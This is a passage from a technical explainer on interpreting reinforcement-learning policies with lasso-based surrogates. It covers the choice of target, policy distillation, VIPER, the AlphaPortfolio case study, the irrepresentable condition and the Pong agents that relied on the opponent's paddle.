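With K actions, K − 1 differences are enough to determine all the others. For example, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Variable selection for estimating optimal treatment regimes with multiple treatments*, choose one medical treatment as the reference and work with each remaining treatment's expected outcome minus the reference's.

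The lasso's result can depend on which action is the reference. Suppose a policy has ten actions and an input adds 1 to the value of only one action. If any other action is the reference, the input has a coefficient of 1 in one difference and 0 in the other eight. If the affected action is the reference, the input has a coefficient of −1 in all nine. A default action such as "do nothing" is a sensible reference if the system has one.

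Subtracting the mean of all the action values avoids the choice. In the same example, the input then has a coefficient of 0.9 for the affected action and −0.1 for each of the others, and any λ between 0.1 and 0.9 keeps only the 0.9 coefficient. Subtracting the mean is probably the best default for a global surrogate. To get a single list of inputs, the analyst can apply the group lasso to each input's coefficients across all the differences, which keeps the input in all of them or none.

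The surrogate can also predict each action's value minus the best action's value, which shows how much reward the policy would lose by choosing each alternative. Because the best action changes from state to state, this difference isn't linear even when every action value is. For the robot, Q(go) minus the best value is d − 0.5v when it brakes and zero when it goes, and with normally distributed inputs a linear formula reproduces only about 73% of the variance. This target suits a local surrogate better, because the best action usually stays the same close to a given state. The difference in value between the chosen action and the runner-up then explains why the policy chose one over the other.

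### Variables that predict and variables that prescribe

Statisticians who design treatment rules face the same choice of target. The patient's measurements are the inputs, the treatment is the action and the health outcome is the reward. *Variable Selection for Qualitative Interactions* (Gunter, Zhu and Murphy, 2011) points out that selection methods built for prediction tend to downplay variables that predict little but matter for the decision. *Sequential Advantage Selection for Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Fan, Lu and Song, 2014) explains that Gunter and colleagues separate *predictive* variables, which improve the estimate of the outcome, from *prescriptive* variables, which help to choose the treatment. Clinical studies such as *Individual Prediction of Optimal Treatment Allocation Between Electroconvulsive Therapy or Ketamine* call a variable "prognostic" if it predicts a patient's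 outcome without indicating which treatment would work best, and the robot's battery charge is prognostic in this sense.

A prescriptive variable must have a *qualitative interaction* with the treatment, meaning that the better treatment changes as the variable changes. This is stricter than requiring a nonzero coefficient in the value difference. For example, a drug may help older patients more than younger ones and still be the right choice for both.

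Gunter and colleagues proposed a score for this, the S-score. Fan and colleagues write it as a sum over patients, and dividing by their number gives

S_j = average of [ max_a Q̂(x_j, a) − Q̂(x_j, â) ]

Here Q̂(x_j, a) is the outcome predicted from variable j and treatment a alone, and â is the best treatment when nothing is known about the patient. The score is the average improvement in predicted outcome from learning variable j before choosing a treatment. It depends on how much the variable changes the treatment's effect and how often it changes which treatment is best.

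For the original robot, with normally distributed inputs, the scores are about 0.40 for distance, 0.20 for speed and zero for battery and temperature. The lasso gave identical coefficients to the robot whose value difference is 2 + d − 0.5v, but that robot's scores are only about 0.008 for distance and practically zero for speed.

Fan and colleagues note that because the S-score considers one variable at a time, it can pick up variables that are merely correlated with prescriptive ones and miss variables that matter only in combination. In their alternative, the analyst selects the most useful variable, recalculates how much each remaining one would add, and repeats this until the next addition would be below 1% of the accumulated benefit. For the original robot, distance comes first with 0.40. Speed then adds about 0.05, a quarter of what it scores alone, because most decisions can already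 be made correctly from distance alone. That is still about 11% of the total, above the 1% cutoff, so the analyst keeps speed.

*Optimal individualized decision rules from a multi-arm trial*, which compares methods for choosing the interval between blood donations in the UK, describes a procedure by Qian and Murphy that uses the lasso. It fits a lasso regression of the outcome on the patient's variables, the treatment and the products of the two, then recommends the treatment with the best predicted outcome. In the robot's case, the coefficients of the products would be those of the value difference, and battery would appear only outside the products. Fan and colleagues object that such a penalty does not directly target prescriptive variables. A term can stay in the regression because it improves the prediction of the outcome, even if it never changes the recommendation.

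In medicine, each patient in such a study receives one treatment, so researchers can't observe the difference between two treatments for the same patient. They have to estimate it, which requires assumptions, such as that no unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. The difference is much easier to get for a policy with action values, because the network gives the value of every action in the same state and the analyst can subtract one from another.

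In one of Fang and Liu's harder simulations, with 500 patients, 50 variables and three treatments, adding a lasso penalty cut the share of wrong treatment choices from 21.6% to 9.5%. The penalised fit kept all three prescriptive variables, but also about three irrelevant ones on average, probably because the researchers chose λ by cross-validation.

### Inputs that matter only for predicting the next state

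Some reinforcement learning systems also learn to predict the next state, but a surrogate fitted to those predictions could select far too many inputs. Zhou (2024), in *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shows why. In Zhou's setting, the state has two parts, and only the first affects the reward. The first part may influence the second, but the second does not influence the first. Zhou's example is a boat whose movements send out ripples. Predicting the whole next state requires information about the ripples, but steering the boat does not.

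Zhou proves that, under these assumptions, the best policy and its action values depend only on the part of the state that affects the reward. The proof works backwards from the final step, where the action value is just the reward and so doesn't depend on the ripples. One step earlier, the action value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. Neither term depends on the ripples, and the same argument applies to every earlier step.

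Estimating those action values from data is harder. In a simulation with 50 state variables, 10 of them relevant, Zhou compared two methods. The first applied the lasso directly to estimates of the action values and dropped small coefficients. The second used the lasso to find which variables predict the reward, then fitted the action values with only those variables. Both found the relevant variables about equally well, but the first also included many irrelevant ones. Zhou explains that selection errors at the last step can grow as the method works backwards, because nearly every variable helps to predict some part of the next state.

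The theorem covers the best policy, but a trained network may be far from it. The network could have learned to respond to ripples, in which case an accurate surrogate should select them. Filtering by reward also removes less than taking the value difference does. For example, Zhou's filter would keep the robot's battery.

### Explaining the difference between two policies

Sometimes the question is what changed when a new policy replaced an old one. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, study this for doctors who have to decide whether to adopt a suggested treatment policy. Both the suggested policy and current practice are logistic formulas that give the probability of treatment, with coefficients β and b respectively. The method chooses β to maximise

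expected reward(β) − λ · Σⱼ |βⱼ − bⱼ|

This penalty pulls coefficients towards current practice instead of towards zero. Many coefficients stay at or close to their present values, and the few that change form the explanation. A doctor might learn that the new policy for treating low blood pressure differs from current practice only in the weight it gives to heart rate. Weisenthal and colleagues argue that λ should depend on the stakes. In intensive care, where a wrong decision can kill within minutes, a policy that departs from practice in very few coefficients may be preferable even if its expected improvement is smaller.

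Their method trains a new policy, but the idea also applies to surrogates. The analyst can subtract the old policy's value difference from the new one's in each state and fit the lasso to the result. Suppose engineers retrain the robot to be more cautious in the cold, and its value difference becomes d − 0.5v + 0.6t. At λ = 0.4, a surrogate for the new policy contains distance, speed and temperature, while a surrogate for the change contains only temperature, with a coefficient of 0.2.

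The two policies' value differences need a common scale before they are compared. If retraining doubled every action value, the robot would behave as before, but the change in its value difference would be d − 0.5v and the surrogate would select both inputs. Dividing each policy's value difference by its standard deviation prevents this.

### What policy distillation found

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) compared these targets in *Policy Distillation*, though their purpose was to compress large networks into smaller ones. They trained "student" networks to imitate deep Q-networks that played Atari games, using one of three targets: the action values, fitted with squared error; the single best action; or probabilities calculated from the action values with the temperature formula. In this comparison, each student had the same architecture as its teacher. Play began from positions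 taken from human games, so students could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

| Game | Action values | Best action | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

The figures are the students' scores as a percentage of the teacher's. Students trained to fit action values scored lowest in all four games, even though training reduced the squared error. Rusu and colleagues explain that the best action's value is often only slightly higher than the others, and squared error gives such small differences little weight. They also worried that a student trained on the best action alone could copy noise from an imperfect teacher, since this training treats one action as correct even when several are almost equally good.

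The robot example suggests another reason why probabilities did better. A term that raises every action value equally, like the battery term, doesn't change the probabilities, so a student fitted to them doesn't have to learn it. A student fitted to the action values has to reproduce that term accurately before its errors are small enough for it to choose the right actions. This probably matters even more for a sparse linear surrogate, which has far fewer parameters than a full-sized network.

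Rusu and colleagues settled on a temperature of 0.01, so the probabilities in the experiment mostly recorded which action was best. At that temperature, a value difference of 0.3 between two actions makes the better one practically certain, while a difference of 0.01 gives it a probability of 73%. The target therefore separates near-ties from clear decisions but hardly distinguishes among clear decisions. The approach is still in use. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) applies it to mobile networks.

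The table compares scores, which don't measure fidelity to the teacher. A Q*bert student that scores 155% of its teacher's result must be playing differently from its teacher, and that difference would be an error if the student were meant to explain the teacher.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees small enough for mathematical proofs about their behaviour. Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a tree to copy the actions of a neural policy, but it samples some states more often than others. The weight of a state is

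V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is the cost of taking the worst action there. With two actions, this is simply the size of the value difference. The robot's weight is 0.3 in a state where it narrowly prefers to go and 2 in a state where braking is clearly better.

They prove that unweighted accuracy can favour the worse copy of a neural policy. In their example, one simple policy disagrees with the neural policy in a share of states that shrinks as the task gets longer, but one of those mistakes loses the entire reward. Another disagrees in a much larger share of states but earns almost the maximum reward. Unweighted accuracy favours the first policy, even though its disagreements lose more reward in total.

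VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of those learned by DAgger, an earlier imitation method that uses only the teacher's actions. They also played perfectly on a version of Pong that supplies object positions instead of pixels. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

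Such weights are most useful for a lasso surrogate when it predicts the action, because squared error on the value difference already penalises large misses in states where the choice of action matters a lot. Fang and Liu fit a weighted logistic lasso in which each treatment's weight is its expected outcome minus that of the worst treatment. For the best treatment, this equals VIPER's weight.

Because the weights use the worst available action, a state can receive a high weight for one disastrous option that the policy would never choose, even if the real choice is between two harmless ones. The weights also help only moderately with rare inputs. For the robot with a bumper switch that lowers the value difference by 2 and is on in 1% of states, weighting by the size of the value difference raises those states' share of the fit to only about 2.3%.

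VIPER also runs each new tree and records the states it reaches, along with the action the neural policy would take in each. This makes sense for a tree that will replace the policy. A surrogate that only explains the policy does not act, so on-policy data, recorded while the policy itself was acting, is the more natural choice.

### A comparison on sepsis treatment

In *From Black Box to Bedside* (2025), Lan, Yu and Charles trained deep Q-networks on intensive-care records to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They distilled the networks into shallow decision trees using three targets: the chosen action, the action probabilities and the action values. The trees reached a fidelity of at least 0.998.

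With fidelity that close to 1, the targets can differ very little on this measure, but the trees could still use different inputs. The severity of a patient's illness probably affects the expected outcome of every treatment, much as battery charge affects both of the robot's action values. A tree fitted to action values may therefore split on severity even where severity doesn't affect the choice of treatment. A fidelity score alone wouldn't reveal this, so the inputs selected under each target would need to be compared.

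The study also raised agreement between the networks and clinicians from 0.231 to 0.906 by training the networks partly to imitate the clinicians' recorded decisions. This training changes the policy, so a tree distilled from the new network may use different inputs and still explain that network correctly.

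## A full example from portfolio management

AlphaPortfolio, a system for trading US shares, is much larger than the robot's policy, which fits on one line. It has 612 inputs for every stock, and Cong (2026), in *Generative AI and Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning for Asset Pricing and Investment Management*, puts its size at a few million parameters. Cong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *AlphaPortfolio*, trained it by reinforcement learning and then used the lasso to find out which inputs drive its trades.

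### From company data to trades

Each month the system receives 51 measures of every stock for each of the previous 12 months, or 612 inputs per stock. The measures include recent returns, profit margins, changes in inventory and the gap between buying and selling prices. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, condenses each stock's 12 months into a list of numbers. A second network compares each stock with all the others and gives it a *winner score* between −1 and 1.

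The system then sorts the stocks by score. It buys the top 10% and sells short the bottom 10%, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall. In the top group, stock i receives this share of the money:

exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here s is the winner score, and the sum runs over the group. The bottom group follows the same formula with −s in place of s. The system takes no position in the other 80% of stocks.

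The reward in training was the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. (The usual definition first subtracts the return on a safe asset.) A portfolio that earns 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. Cong and colleagues repeatedly picked a random month from data from 1965 to 1989, let the system trade for the next 12 months, and adjusted the network to raise the Sharpe ratio of those 12 monthly returns. They tested the system on data from 1990 to 2016, updating the network once a year.

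### Why the score is not a forecast

A winner score of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular return. Adding 0.1 to every score in a month wouldn't change the order of the stocks or their shares of the money, just as the robot's battery charge raises both action values without affecting the choice. Training rewards the portfolio that the scores produce and never compares a stock's score with its return, so a stock with a high expected return can get a low score if it would make the portfolio more volatile. Cong and colleagues think this is why the system tends to avoid small, rarely traded stocks.

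They also trained a transformer to predict returns and traded equal amounts of the stocks with the highest and lowest predictions. This portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.94. A transformer trained directly to maximize the Sharpe ratio reached 1.55, and adding the second network, which compares stocks, raised this to 2.00.

The winner score is therefore a sensible target for a surrogate meant to explain the trades. Cong and colleagues fit a separate surrogate each month, so its constant can absorb anything that raises every score equally that month. The match between target and behaviour is still imperfect, because the lasso minimises squared error over all the stocks, including the 80% that the system doesn't trade. It penalises a large error in the middle of the ranking, which may not affect the portfolio, more than a small error near the 10% cutoff, which can change the portfolio's holdings.

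### From 612 inputs to 50–60 terms

The distillation procedure repeats these steps for each month of the test period:

1. Record the winner score of every stock.
2. Calculate the gradient of each score with respect to each of the stock's inputs. This is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and everything else stays fixed.
3. Average the absolute gradients over the stocks and keep the top K% of inputs.
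4. Form the squares and pairwise products of those inputs.
5. Run the lasso on the inputs, squares and products, with λ set so that 50–60 terms remain.
6. Refit a regression to those terms.
7. Calculate new scores from the refitted formula and trade on them under the original rules.

Cong and colleagues set λ to give a formula of 50–60 terms because the system receives about that many measures. They did not choose λ by cross-validation.

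The screening in step 3 makes the problem much smaller. Without it, the 612 inputs, their squares and their 186,966 pairwise products would give more than 188,000 candidate terms. The data average about 2,900 stocks a month, so that is about 65 terms for every stock. Keeping 10% of the inputs, for example, would leave 61 inputs and 1,952 terms.

Screening also adds information that the lasso doesn't have, because the gradient comes from the network itself. The lasso uses only recorded inputs and scores, so it can select a proxy input. If the network's output doesn't depend on an input, the gradient is zero for every stock, and screening removes the input before the lasso is fitted. The robot's value difference, d − 0.5v, has mean absolute gradients of 1 for distance, 0.5 for speed and 0 for battery and temperature. Keeping the top half of the inputs would remove battery and temperature even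 if they were strongly correlated with distance.

Averaging absolute gradients prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. Suppose a score contains the square of a standardised, normally distributed input. The gradient is positive when the input is above average and negative when it is below, so the average gradient and the input's coefficient in a linear regression are both zero. The average absolute gradient is about 1.6, so the input has a good chance of passing the screen.

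However, a gradient only measures the effect of very small changes. If a policy's score jumped when speed passed a fixed limit and stayed flat otherwise, its gradient would be zero in almost every state, and screening could discard speed even though it determines the score. The inputs also need to be on a common scale, as they do for the lasso.

The network's winner score for each stock also depends partly on the other stocks, but the formula contains only that stock's own inputs, so it can't compare one stock with another. The monthly refit may capture some of the missing effect, because the coefficients can change with the market.

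### Trading on the distilled scores

| Stocks included | Portfolio | Sharpe ratio | Yearly return | Standard deviation | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Original | 2.00 | 17.0% | 8.5% | 0.26 |
| All | Distilled | 1.02 | 16.8% | 16.4% | 0.60 |
| Without the smallest 10% | Original | 2.31 | 17.1% | 7.4% | 0.24 |
| Without the smallest 10% | Distilled | 1.79 | 22.2% | 12.4% | 0.40 |
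| Without the smallest 20% | Original | 2.21 | 18.1% | 8.2% | 0.26 |
| Without the smallest 20% | Distilled | 2.04 | 19.2% | 9.4% | 0.40 |

These figures come from the 2021 draft. The May 2026 version of *AlphaPortfolio* (Cong, Tang and Wang, 2026) again reports a Sharpe ratio above two for the original system and still uses gradients and polynomial terms to explain it.

The distilled portfolio's Sharpe ratio is 92% of the original's when the smallest 20% of companies are excluded, but only 51% when all stocks are included. With all stocks, the two portfolios' average returns are almost the same, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from higher volatility. The formula seems to identify stocks that do well on average but miss much of what the network learned about limiting risk, at least where small companies are involved.

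A distilled portfolio can have a good Sharpe ratio without closely matching the original. With the smallest 10% of stocks excluded, the distilled portfolio earned about five percentage points a year more than the original, so the two must have held different stocks or different amounts of them. The distilled portfolio also replaced its holdings between 1.5 and 2.3 times as fast. Some of this extra trading probably comes from refitting the formula every month, since new coefficients can reorder the stocks even when the companies' data have barely changed. Cong and colleagues don't report the correlation between the original and distilled scores or the share of holdings the two portfolios have in common, either of which would measure fidelity more directly.

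The distilled portfolio isn't an independent trading strategy, because each month's formula requires the network's scores for that month. Cong and colleagues advise against using it in place of the original. They describe a variant that fits a single formula to the scores from the training period and applies it unchanged to later data. This variant shows what the network learned from the training data, while the monthly version shows how the network behaves in the test period. They report similar results but give no figures.

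### Inventory change and squared profit margin

A list of 50–60 terms for every month is too long to read, so Cong and colleagues ranked the terms. For each month, they added up the absolute coefficients of each measure's 12 monthly copies, treating its squares as a separate measure. They did this both with and without squares and products available to the lasso.

The most stable finding is that inventory change (relative to a company's total assets) was among the top three terms in 97.8% of months without squared terms and 82.4% with them. The top position was much less stable. Inventory change ranked first in 63.3% of months without squared terms but in 21.0% with them, when squared profit margin ranked first in 45.7%. The network and the data were the same in both analyses, so the apparent main driver of the trades depends on which terms the analyst includes in the lasso.

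Adding up the 12 copies makes sense because the lasso can easily swap one month's copy for another, and the sum stays about the same whichever it picks. Swaps are easy because the system repeats the previous month's figure when a company hasn't published a new one, so a quarterly figure takes only four or five different values across the 12 copies.

The sum can also exaggerate a measure's importance. Suppose two nearly identical copies have coefficients of 5 and −4.9. Their absolute values add up to 9.9, but raising both copies by one unit changes the score by only 0.1. Cong and colleagues find that some measures have opposite signs in different months and suggest that the network may be responding to how they change over time, but correlation between the copies could produce the same pattern. This is less of a worry for inventory change, because its signs consistently agreed with economic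 theory in a separate analysis of the ten leading measures.

Cong and colleagues also summarised the monthly formulas in another way. They averaged each term's coefficient over the months and calculated its t-value, which is large when the coefficient is consistent relative to its size. This time they kept the 12 copies separate and repeated the analysis for each group of stocks:

| Stocks included | Term with the largest t-value | Next largest |
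|---|---|---|
| All | Squared price-earnings ratio | Squared sales-to-price ratio |
| Without the smallest 10% | Tobin's Q | Squared Tobin's Q |
| Without the smallest 20% | Tobin's Q | Idiosyncratic volatility |

Idiosyncratic volatility is the variation in a stock's return that market factors don't explain. Tobin's Q roughly compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets. It ranks first when the smallest companies are left out, but isn't among the roughly 50 leading terms for the full set of stocks.

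Squared profit margin is missing from all three lists, even though it ranked first in nearly half of all months by the other method. Inventory change appears only as a square or multiplied by another measure. A possible explanation is that the lasso selects different monthly copies at different times, so the total over the 12 copies can be large every month while the average coefficient of each copy stays small and erratic. A reader would name different inputs depending on which summary they used.

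### Changes in the ranking while the network stays the same

Cong and colleagues report that the leading terms change over time. Trading measures, such as recent returns and volatility, tend to matter more when company finances matter less, with a correlation of −0.33 between the importance of the two groups. They see this as a sign that different economic mechanisms matter at different times.

But the network changed only once a year. Between updates, a change in the ranking must come from the month's data or from the lasso's selection. The network may respond to different inputs in different market conditions, since its response to one input can depend on the others. The lasso may also be swapping correlated inputs. Part of the negative correlation could also arise because one group can move up a ranking only if another moves down. An analyst could separate these explanations by running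 the same month's stocks through the networks from two different years and by refitting the surrogate to random subsets of stocks from a single month.

A network can also keep relying on an input that is no longer useful, which affects what Cong and colleagues conclude about the stock market. Thomas and Zhang showed in 2002 that rising inventories predict lower returns. Because inventory change still ranks high in later years, Cong and colleagues infer that investors have not traded this pattern away. But the network learned mainly from data before 1990, and a few update rounds a year may not remove its reliance on inventory change. Testing the claim would require checking whether inventory change still predicts returns, or whether a network trained without it performs worse.

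### What the gradients establish

AlphaPortfolio's action is a set of portfolio shares, and almost any change in a traded stock's score alters those shares a little. If any change in the action counts as reliance, the network probably relies on all 612 inputs, so it is more useful to ask how much it relies on each.

The gradients are partial evidence because they show how the network's own score responds to each input, but only for tiny changes. The procedure uses them only to choose which inputs enter the lasso, and the published rankings come from the regression coefficients. Cong and colleagues did not replace inventory change with a neutral value and record how the trades changed, so inventory change remains a strong but unconfirmed candidate for a major input.

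A regression on the scores can also pick out variables that the network doesn't rely on. In another analysis, Cong and colleagues measured how much each company's official filings discuss various topics, and regressed the winner scores on the results. Profitability had a coefficient of 0.14 and real estate one of −0.24, so companies that write more about property tend to have lower scores. The network can't rely on any of these topics, because it never received the text of the filings. The topics must be correlated with something in its 612 inputs. Cong and colleagues offer the regression as a first step towards describing the portfolio, and it may help an investor do that, but changing the wording of a filing would not change the network's trades.

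An investor who needs certainty about the inputs could use a model that is simple from the start. *AlphaGlass* describes one that turns company measures into additive signals with few interactions and trains them directly on an investment objective such as the Sharpe ratio. Investors can trace its portfolio weights to particular measures without a surrogate.

### Detecting a problem in another version

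Cong and colleagues also built a version of AlphaPortfolio that replaces the transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the 12 months in sequence. It performed better, with Sharpe ratios of 2.19 on all stocks, 3.06 without the smallest 10% and 2.97 without the smallest 20%.

In the distilled models for all three groups of stocks, every leading term came from either the first or the last of the 12 months. The pattern remained when the researchers changed the number of months. It's reasonable for the latest data to matter most, but it's hard to see why data from a year ago should matter so much more than data from six months ago.

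Cong and colleagues suspect *exploding gradients*, a known problem in networks that process sequences, where the effect of a small change can multiply from step to step until it is enormous. Engineers often limit the size of gradients during training, but they rarely check whether the problem returns when the trained network receives new data. Another possible explanation, the researchers say, is that gradient-based methods don't suit this kind of network.

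The second explanation is worth considering because the procedure screens inputs by their gradients. If the gradients are very large for the first and last months, screening can discard the months in between before the lasso is fitted. We therefore can't tell from the selected terms whether the network makes little use of those months or the screening removed them too readily. The repeated accounting figures are unlikely to be the whole cause, because the transformer version used the same data and its leading terms include many from the middle months.

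Plotting the gradients by month would be a direct check, and step 2 already produces those gradients. Replacing the middle months with average values and counting the trades that change would then show how much the network uses those months.

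## When inputs are correlated

AlphaPortfolio's ranking of inputs was unstable partly because the lasso could swap one month's copy of a measure for another. This problem hasn't come up in the robot example so far because the robot's inputs are independent. Inputs recorded from a working policy rarely are, and correlation between them can cause a worse error than swapping copies of the same measure: the lasso can select an input that the policy never uses over the inputs that it does use.

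### How a policy ties its own inputs together

Some correlations come from the environment, such as when cold weather lowers both the temperature reading and the battery charge. Others come from the policy's own actions. The robot brakes when an obstacle is close, so low speeds and short distances occur together in its recordings. On-policy data contain few states in which the robot is moving fast near an obstacle, because the policy avoids them. A robot driving at random down the same corridor would produce a different correlation.

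Suppose distance and speed have a correlation of 0.5 in the robot's recordings, while its value difference is still d − 0.5v. A long distance raises the value difference, but the robot is usually also moving fast then, which lowers it. At this correlation the two effects cancel, so speed is uncorrelated with the value difference even though the policy relies on it. The lasso now adds speed only when λ falls below 0.25, instead of 0.5. At λ = 0.3 the surrogate is 0.45d, compared with 0.7d − 0.2v when the inputs were independent.

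The policy's own actions can also create proxy inputs. Suppose the robot has a sensor for the heat of its brake pads, and the policy ignores it. Braking for obstacles heats the pads, and a robot that has just passed several obstacles will probably meet another soon, so hot pads predict more braking. A surrogate that selected pad heat might predict the robot's actions quite well, but cooling the pads would not change what the robot does.

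### A proxy that enters first

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot's value difference is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and x₂ is the grip of the floor. A third input, x₃, is the robot's average speed over the last minute. The policy doesn't use x₃, but the robot has been driving faster wherever it had room and grip, so x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with both x₁ and x₂. Distance and grip are independent, and all three inputs have a variance of 1.

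The covariance of the value difference with x₁ is 1, and so is its covariance with x₂. With x₃ it is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The lasso first admits the input with the largest covariance, which is the proxy, as soon as λ falls below 1.2. While x₃ is alone in the surrogate, its coefficient is 1.2 − λ. The part of the value difference that remains unexplained then has this covariance with x₁:

1 − 0.6(1.2 − λ) = 0.28 + 0.6λ

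Distance and grip both enter when λ falls below 0.7. For λ between 0.7 and zero, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are each 1 − 10λ/7, and the coefficient of x₃ is 5λ/7.

| λ | Distance x₁ | Grip x₂ | Average speed x₃ (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

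For λ between 0.7 and 1.2, the surrogate's only input is x₃, a proxy that the policy ignores. Refitting without a penalty gives 1.2x₃, which reproduces 72% of the variance, so an analyst who wanted the shortest adequate explanation might well stop there. For smaller λ, the surrogate includes the inputs the policy uses, but it also contains x₃ until λ reaches zero.

Refitting helps when λ is below 0.7. Least squares on all three inputs gives exactly x₁ + x₂, with a coefficient of zero for the proxy, because the policy's outputs have no noise and the true formula is linear. The adaptive lasso would also exclude the proxy if it started from these estimates.

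This remedy can fail when the policy isn't linear. Suppose a policy's value difference is 1 when distance is above average and −1 when it is below, and the robot also has a warning light that comes on at exactly the same point but that the policy never reads. A surrogate that uses only the light fits perfectly, while one that uses only distance explains about 64% of the variance if distance is normally distributed. The lasso selects only the light at every λ between 0 and 1, and refitting confirms the choice.

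### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso can find the right inputs. They assume that the target is a linear formula plus noise, in which some inputs have coefficients of exactly zero. Write C₁₁ for the matrix of correlations among the relevant inputs, C₂₁ for the correlations between the irrelevant inputs and the relevant ones, and s for the list of signs (+1 or −1) of the relevant coefficients. The *irrepresentable condition* is that every entry of

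|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ s|

is below 1. To check it for one irrelevant input, regress that input on the relevant ones, multiply each regression coefficient by the sign of the corresponding coefficient in the true formula, and add up the results. The total has to lie strictly between −1 and 1.

For the delivery robot's average speed, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. Suppose the lasso selected only distance and grip. It would shrink each coefficient by λ, leaving λx₁ + λx₂ unexplained. The proxy's covariance with this remainder is 1.2λ, but the lasso can exclude an input only if its covariance with the remainder is at most λ. Lowering λ shrinks the covariance and the threshold in proportion, so no positive λ makes the lasso select only distance and grip.

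Whether the condition holds depends on the signs of the coefficients as well as the correlations. If the value difference were x₁ − x₂, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the condition would hold with the same data. Zhao and Yu simulated this contrast with 1,000 observations and a proxy that had a correlation of two thirds with each of two relevant inputs. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso picked the proxy first and never removed it, but when they were −2 and 3, the lasso excluded it at a suitable λ.

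More data does not help. Zhao and Yu proved that if the total is 1 or more, the probability that some λ gives the right selection does not approach 1 as the sample grows. In a surrogate for a policy, more states only bring the sample correlations closer to their true values and the lasso solution closer to the table above, so an analyst with a million states would get the wrong answer more reliably than one with a thousand.

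The condition can hold even when inputs are correlated. It holds when only one input is relevant, unless another is an exact copy, and when every pair of inputs has the same positive correlation. It also holds if every correlation is smaller in magnitude than 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant inputs. That limit is 1/3 for two relevant inputs but only about 0.05 for ten, and few recordings of a working policy would have correlations that small throughout.

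Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds more generally by drawing 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes. With 64 inputs, it held for 68.6% of the matrices when 8 inputs were relevant and for 4.3% when 16 were. With 256 inputs, 64 of them relevant, it never held. Correlations in a policy's recordings don't look like random matrices, so these percentages don't apply directly, but they suggest that a policy with many relevant inputs is much harder to explain correctly.

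An analyst can't simply test the condition on the inputs the lasso selected, because the condition depends on which inputs are truly relevant. At λ = 0.9, the delivery robot's surrogate contains only average speed. If that were the only relevant input, the total would be 0.6 each for distance and grip, and the condition would appear to hold.

### Duplicate inputs

If two inputs are identical, the lasso has no basis for choosing between them. Suppose a policy's value difference equals the distance to an obstacle, and the observation includes identical readings of that distance from a laser and a sonar. At λ = 0.2, the two coefficients must add up to 0.8. Giving 0.8 to the laser, 0.8 to the sonar or 0.4 to each produces the same error and penalty.

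Software still returns a single answer. A program that starts with every coefficient at zero and adjusts one at a time gives the whole 0.8 to whichever column comes first and leaves the other at zero, so reordering the columns would change the explanation. The network itself might use the laser, the sonar or an average of the two. All three would produce the same behavior in every recorded state, but different behavior if the laser failed.

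Near-duplicate inputs differ slightly, so the data contain only a little information about which one matters. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, estimating their separate coefficients with a given precision takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many observations as if they were uncorrelated. This factor is about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and 25 at 0.98. It applies to random error, which more data can reduce. Fitting a straight line to a curved policy also causes systematic error, which can favour the wrong near-duplicate however many states the analyst records.

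### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest real example of this problem is the Pong agents that could no longer catch the ball once the opponent's paddle was hidden. Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball every ten frames. Their vertical positions had a correlation of 0.996. Because this agent had learned nothing, the correlation must come from the game's rule for moving the opponent and not from a trained policy.

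The researchers discovered the agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle through a decision tree. They trained a small network on the objects' positions and the relations between them, such as distances, then used VIPER to turn it into a tree. In one state they examined, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and seemed largely to ignore the ball. They looked closely at the opponent only after seeing this, and noticed that it follows the ball's height with a small delay. They suggest that the agents favoured the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, making the paddle a steadier signal.

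They then tested the idea by hiding the opponent while it kept playing. The pixel-based and tree-based agents' scores both fell to the level of random play. In the original game, the agents had averaged 16.4 and 17.2 points, respectively, against −20.7 for random play.

Hiding the opponent is a weak test because the agents had never seen a screen without one and might have failed for that reason alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but motionless while the ball travels towards the agent. The program reads the ball's direction from the game's memory and overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The paper reports that this change also lowers performance, although an agent that tracked the ball should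 have had little difficulty with it.

Scores in the original game would not have revealed that the agents relied on the opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs and trained again, the new tree-based agents averaged 17.5 points in that game, nearly the same as the 17.2 points of the agents that had the opponent as an input. But the new agents could also play when the opponent was invisible. In a separate experiment, an extra reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

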